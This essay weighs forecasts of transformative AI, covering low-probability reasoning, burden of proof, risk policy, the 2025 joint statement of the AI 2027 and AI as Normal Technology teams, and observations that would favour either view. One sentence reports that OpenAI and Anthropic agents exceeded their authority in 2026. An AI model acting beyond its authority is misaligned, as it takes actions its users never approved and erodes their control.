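A model that gives an event a tiny probability can create false confidence, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained. They were concerned with catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, but their argument applies to any very low probability. When a report calculates the chance of an event, its figure assumes that its own argument is sound. The full chance is:

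P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

X is the event, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it isn't. P(X | A) is the chance of the event if the argument is sound. The overall chance, P(X), is another weighted mixture. It combines the event's chance under the report's model with its chance given everything that could be true if the model fails.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

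Putting the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Physicists also make serious mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the effect of one ingredient, lithium-7.

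A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a gap in the argument. Their corrected figure was even lower, but nobody could have known in advance that the flaw would turn out to be harmless.

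*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same argument to the courts. It reports that a physicist, speaking about a later collider, mentioned a probability below 10^-40 that it would create a disastrous black hole. The real chance could be that small only if the argument behind the figure were almost inconceivably reliable.

An economist's model might similarly give a one in 10,000 chance of 30% annual growth by 2050. If there is a 5% chance that the model doesn't fit AI, and a 10% chance of such growth in that case, the total is about 0.5%, or 50 times the model's figure. But the 5% and the 10% are guesses, and Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of an event if the argument fails is the hardest part to estimate. Their formula gives a good reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it can't show that explosive growth is likely. It also lowers a 99.99%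 forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2050. When a model gives a moderate probability, such as 10%, a small chance that the model is wrong hardly changes the forecast.

One objection is that this reasoning would make it unsafe to drop a pencil, since no argument that doing so is harmless is perfect. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so keeping hold of it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the best estimate is about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's figure.

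One recommendation is to add independent arguments, so that a second still holds if the first fails. A forecaster who thinks explosive growth very unlikely might give separate reasons, such as scarce computing power, slow physical work and legal limits. But these reasons are less independent than they look if one advance, such as AI that can design factories and robots, would weaken several at once.

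### The burden of proof

Forecasters must choose initial weights for precedent and novelty, and people disagree about which of the two needs justifying. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, examined why his forecasts struck people as too wild. He put the chance of AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He thinks these forecasts seem wild because people have a simple reason to give such claims a low starting probability. For example, few people believe a founder who expects to build the next Google, because millions of companies have not become Google.

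Karnofsky also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a century chosen at random has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He argues that we live unusually early in the history of civilisation, and that a 10% chance of founding a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries would by itself give each of those centuries about a one in 1,000 chance. He still needs evidence about 180 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false to move from one in 1,000 to 15%.

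The economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and AI research is only decades old. These facts are relevant, but both result from the industrial revolution, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

The forecast about AI alone needs much less evidence. Davidson's starting estimate, based on past research effort, gives a 20% chance of AI that can do any cognitive task by 2100. Karnofsky discloses that Davidson's report came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run. Raising the 20% to two thirds takes evidence that is only eight times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. A person can therefore reject the claim about the most important century and still accept Karnofsky's forecast of AI.

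In a January 2026 comment on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Richard Chappell objected to treating all periods alike. He thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive in decades that have already seen surprising progress in AI and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. The 2020s fit this description, but the 1960s partly fit it too, and Herbert Simon's prediction from that decade failed. Chappell's point justifies a higher starting weight for the novelty model, but not a weight close to 1.

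The philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict a break with the past. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that predictions of self-improving AI that quickly becomes far more intelligent than people depend on poorly supported assumptions about growth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives his standard as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The claim Thorstad disputes is narrower than Karnofsky's forecast. Both could be right, because AI could automate research by 2100 without becoming many times more intelligent than the cleverest person within months or years.

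A low starting weight already reflects Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. If the novelty model starts at 0.01, an observation three times as likely under that model as under the alternative raises its weight to only about 0.03. The same observation would raise a starting weight of 0.2 to about 0.43. A forecaster who starts at 0.01 and then also dismisses the observation as not extraordinary enough counts the same doubt twice.

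Narayanan and Kapoor call their framework a "historically grounded default" to compare other accounts against. That is reasonable if it means forecasters should start from the precedent model. Leaving that model's weight at 1 until someone proves it wrong would be a mistake, because then moderate evidence could never change the forecast.

### Should probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor also put a burden of proof on anyone who wants governments to restrict AI because of a high estimate of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This burden concerns what justifies a law, so a forecaster could accept it and still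 give the novelty model substantial weight.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12% for extinction by AI before 2100, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

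Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the other is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A comparison using only rare events would need far fewer forecasts, but enough of those events would still have to happen first.

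Their objection is to extinction forecasts. They think it is more feasible to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as the outcomes are clearly defined. The objection therefore applies only weakly to the calculation about office jobs, although the weights in that calculation are also personal judgements.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends assigning probabilities even to long-run, unique or rare events. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she isn't neutral. She argues that stating a probability helps hold forecasters accountable and complements scenarios and written arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor's example weakens her accountability argument for rare events, but not for the milestones that come before them.

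*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a stronger reply, that people must work with rough and contested probabilities when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a $10 billion measure would certainly prevent a loss of $500 billion. A government that rejects it on cost alone is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 2%. Officials therefore need only decide whether the chance is above or below 2%. Even that can be hard, as the middle half of the experts' answers in the tournament included figures on both sides of 2%.

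Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, asks how they can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sort resilience policies into four groups:

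- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building the knowledge and capacity that other defences need, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts in government
- adding defences that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, for example by encouraging competition and the open release of models

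They expect the first three groups to help in any future. The fourth would help if AI develops like past technologies, because more people could use AI to defend themselves and power would be less concentrated. But it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course.

The first three groups are good options when the weights are uncertain, because a government can adopt them without agreeing on a probability. The fourth does depend on a probability, because a government that encourages open models is assuming that the novelty model is unlikely enough, or the harm small enough, for the benefits to outweigh the risk. That decision is also hard to reverse, since nobody can recall a model after people have copied it.

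Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions. They argue that restricting access gains little time, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would rather use that time to help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

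They admit that resilience requires many agencies and companies to work together, and that the American government has done little of this. This is a bigger problem if the novelty model is right, because new dangers could then appear faster than the agencies can respond. LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, recommends that governments keep their options open, and says that this advice assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Because LawAI states the assumption, readers who think the possibility is remote can reject the advice.

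### The joint statement of 2025

In July 2025, some members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams attended a workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, the two teams and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in *Asterisk*.

They agree that AI is a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. It could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. This threshold is much higher than the one for advanced AI. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before reaching it.

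Until then, they expect people whose tasks AI takes over to move to other tasks, and they expect AI research to speed up, but not dramatically. They also agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. That is a clearer test than their later condition about "some future discontinuity".

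Both teams therefore have a precedent model and a novelty model, and differ mainly in how much weight they give each. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve.

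### How the shared predictions stand

The statement's dated predictions concern 2027 to 2029, so results from 2026 can show only how they are doing so far.

Both teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on every benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought it might even do so on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how AI handles unfamiliar environments. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% in March. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI.

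The prediction is on track, but some benchmarks may stop being useful before any system masters them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of that benchmark's software problems, mostly ones that models often failed. At least 59% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. This view is hard to refute because it is also compatible with AI booking flights reliably by then. A demonstration wouldn't show reliability, either. If a travel agent books the wrong city once in 1,000 trips, an AI would need to make about 3,000 bookings in a row without that mistake before we could be 95% sure it was at least as reliable.

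METR found that AI can do a week's work when a computer can check the result, but a website may not reveal a wrong booking until the passenger notices, so the finding doesn't show whether the problem remains. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 are better evidence, and they suggest that it does.

**Independent science.** Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, though the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 fit this prediction, since experts rejected both of the agents' papers. Recent results in mathematics fit it less well. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors,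 and a model that proves theorems people have chosen is not fully independent. Still, this prediction seems the most likely of the three to fail early.

If this shared prediction failed, that would still be evidence for one view over the other. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor gave independent discovery by 2029 a 5% chance and *AI 2027* gave it 45% (these numbers are also invented). The discovery would be nine times as likely under the second view, so seeing it happen would raise a weight of 0.2 on that view to about 0.69.

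One undated claim in the statement, that AI before strong AGI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods", already looks doubtful. Agents now work for hours without help, even though they don't match the best humans at everything and the economy still looks fairly normal.

### Which observations would separate the two views?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' jobs and pay were still increasing. This fits the precedent model, but the *AI 2027* team also expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. Ordinary economic figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence for either side.

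| Observation | If AI follows past technologies | If it doesn't | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI masters most current benchmarks | Likely | Likely | Almost none |
| An agent books the wrong flight in 2028 | Likely | Quite likely | Small |
| Growth and unemployment look ordinary in 2027 | Very likely | Likely | Small |
| AI research becomes many times faster without more computing power | Unlikely | Likely | Large |
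| AI learns an unfamiliar job from a few examples | Unlikely | Likely | Large |
| Ordinary firms hand over whole jobs without reorganising | Unlikely | Likely | Large |
| People who lose tasks to AI can't find others | Unlikely | Likely | Large |

Those who wrote the joint statement might dispute some of these judgements. The fifth row comes from a reader of the statement, who asked whether AI might learn to book complicated trips from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If it could, the need to learn from the real world would slow AI down much less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

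The same reader asked what would follow if AI did 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research while people still supplied the ideas. If the tasks take equal time, an AI that did 70% of them instantly would make research at most 3.3 times as fast. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic is below that limit, so it doesn't show that AI can do the rest of the work. A sustained tenfold increase would be much harder to explain unless AI could do some of the remaining tasks too.

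The statement described ongoing joint work on measurements that could distinguish the two futures. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for AI abilities that could transform real work. They consider such abilities necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. They have since introduced CRUX, which tests AI on long, messy tasks.

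Forecasters should also update when an expected change doesn't happen. Suppose the novelty model gives a 50% chance that AI research will become many times faster by 2028, and the precedent model gives 5%. If 2028 passes without that speedup, the novelty model's weight should fall from 0.2 to about 0.12, and the forecast for office jobs from 12% to about 9%. A forecaster who only postpones the date and leaves the weight at 0.2 has ignored that evidence.
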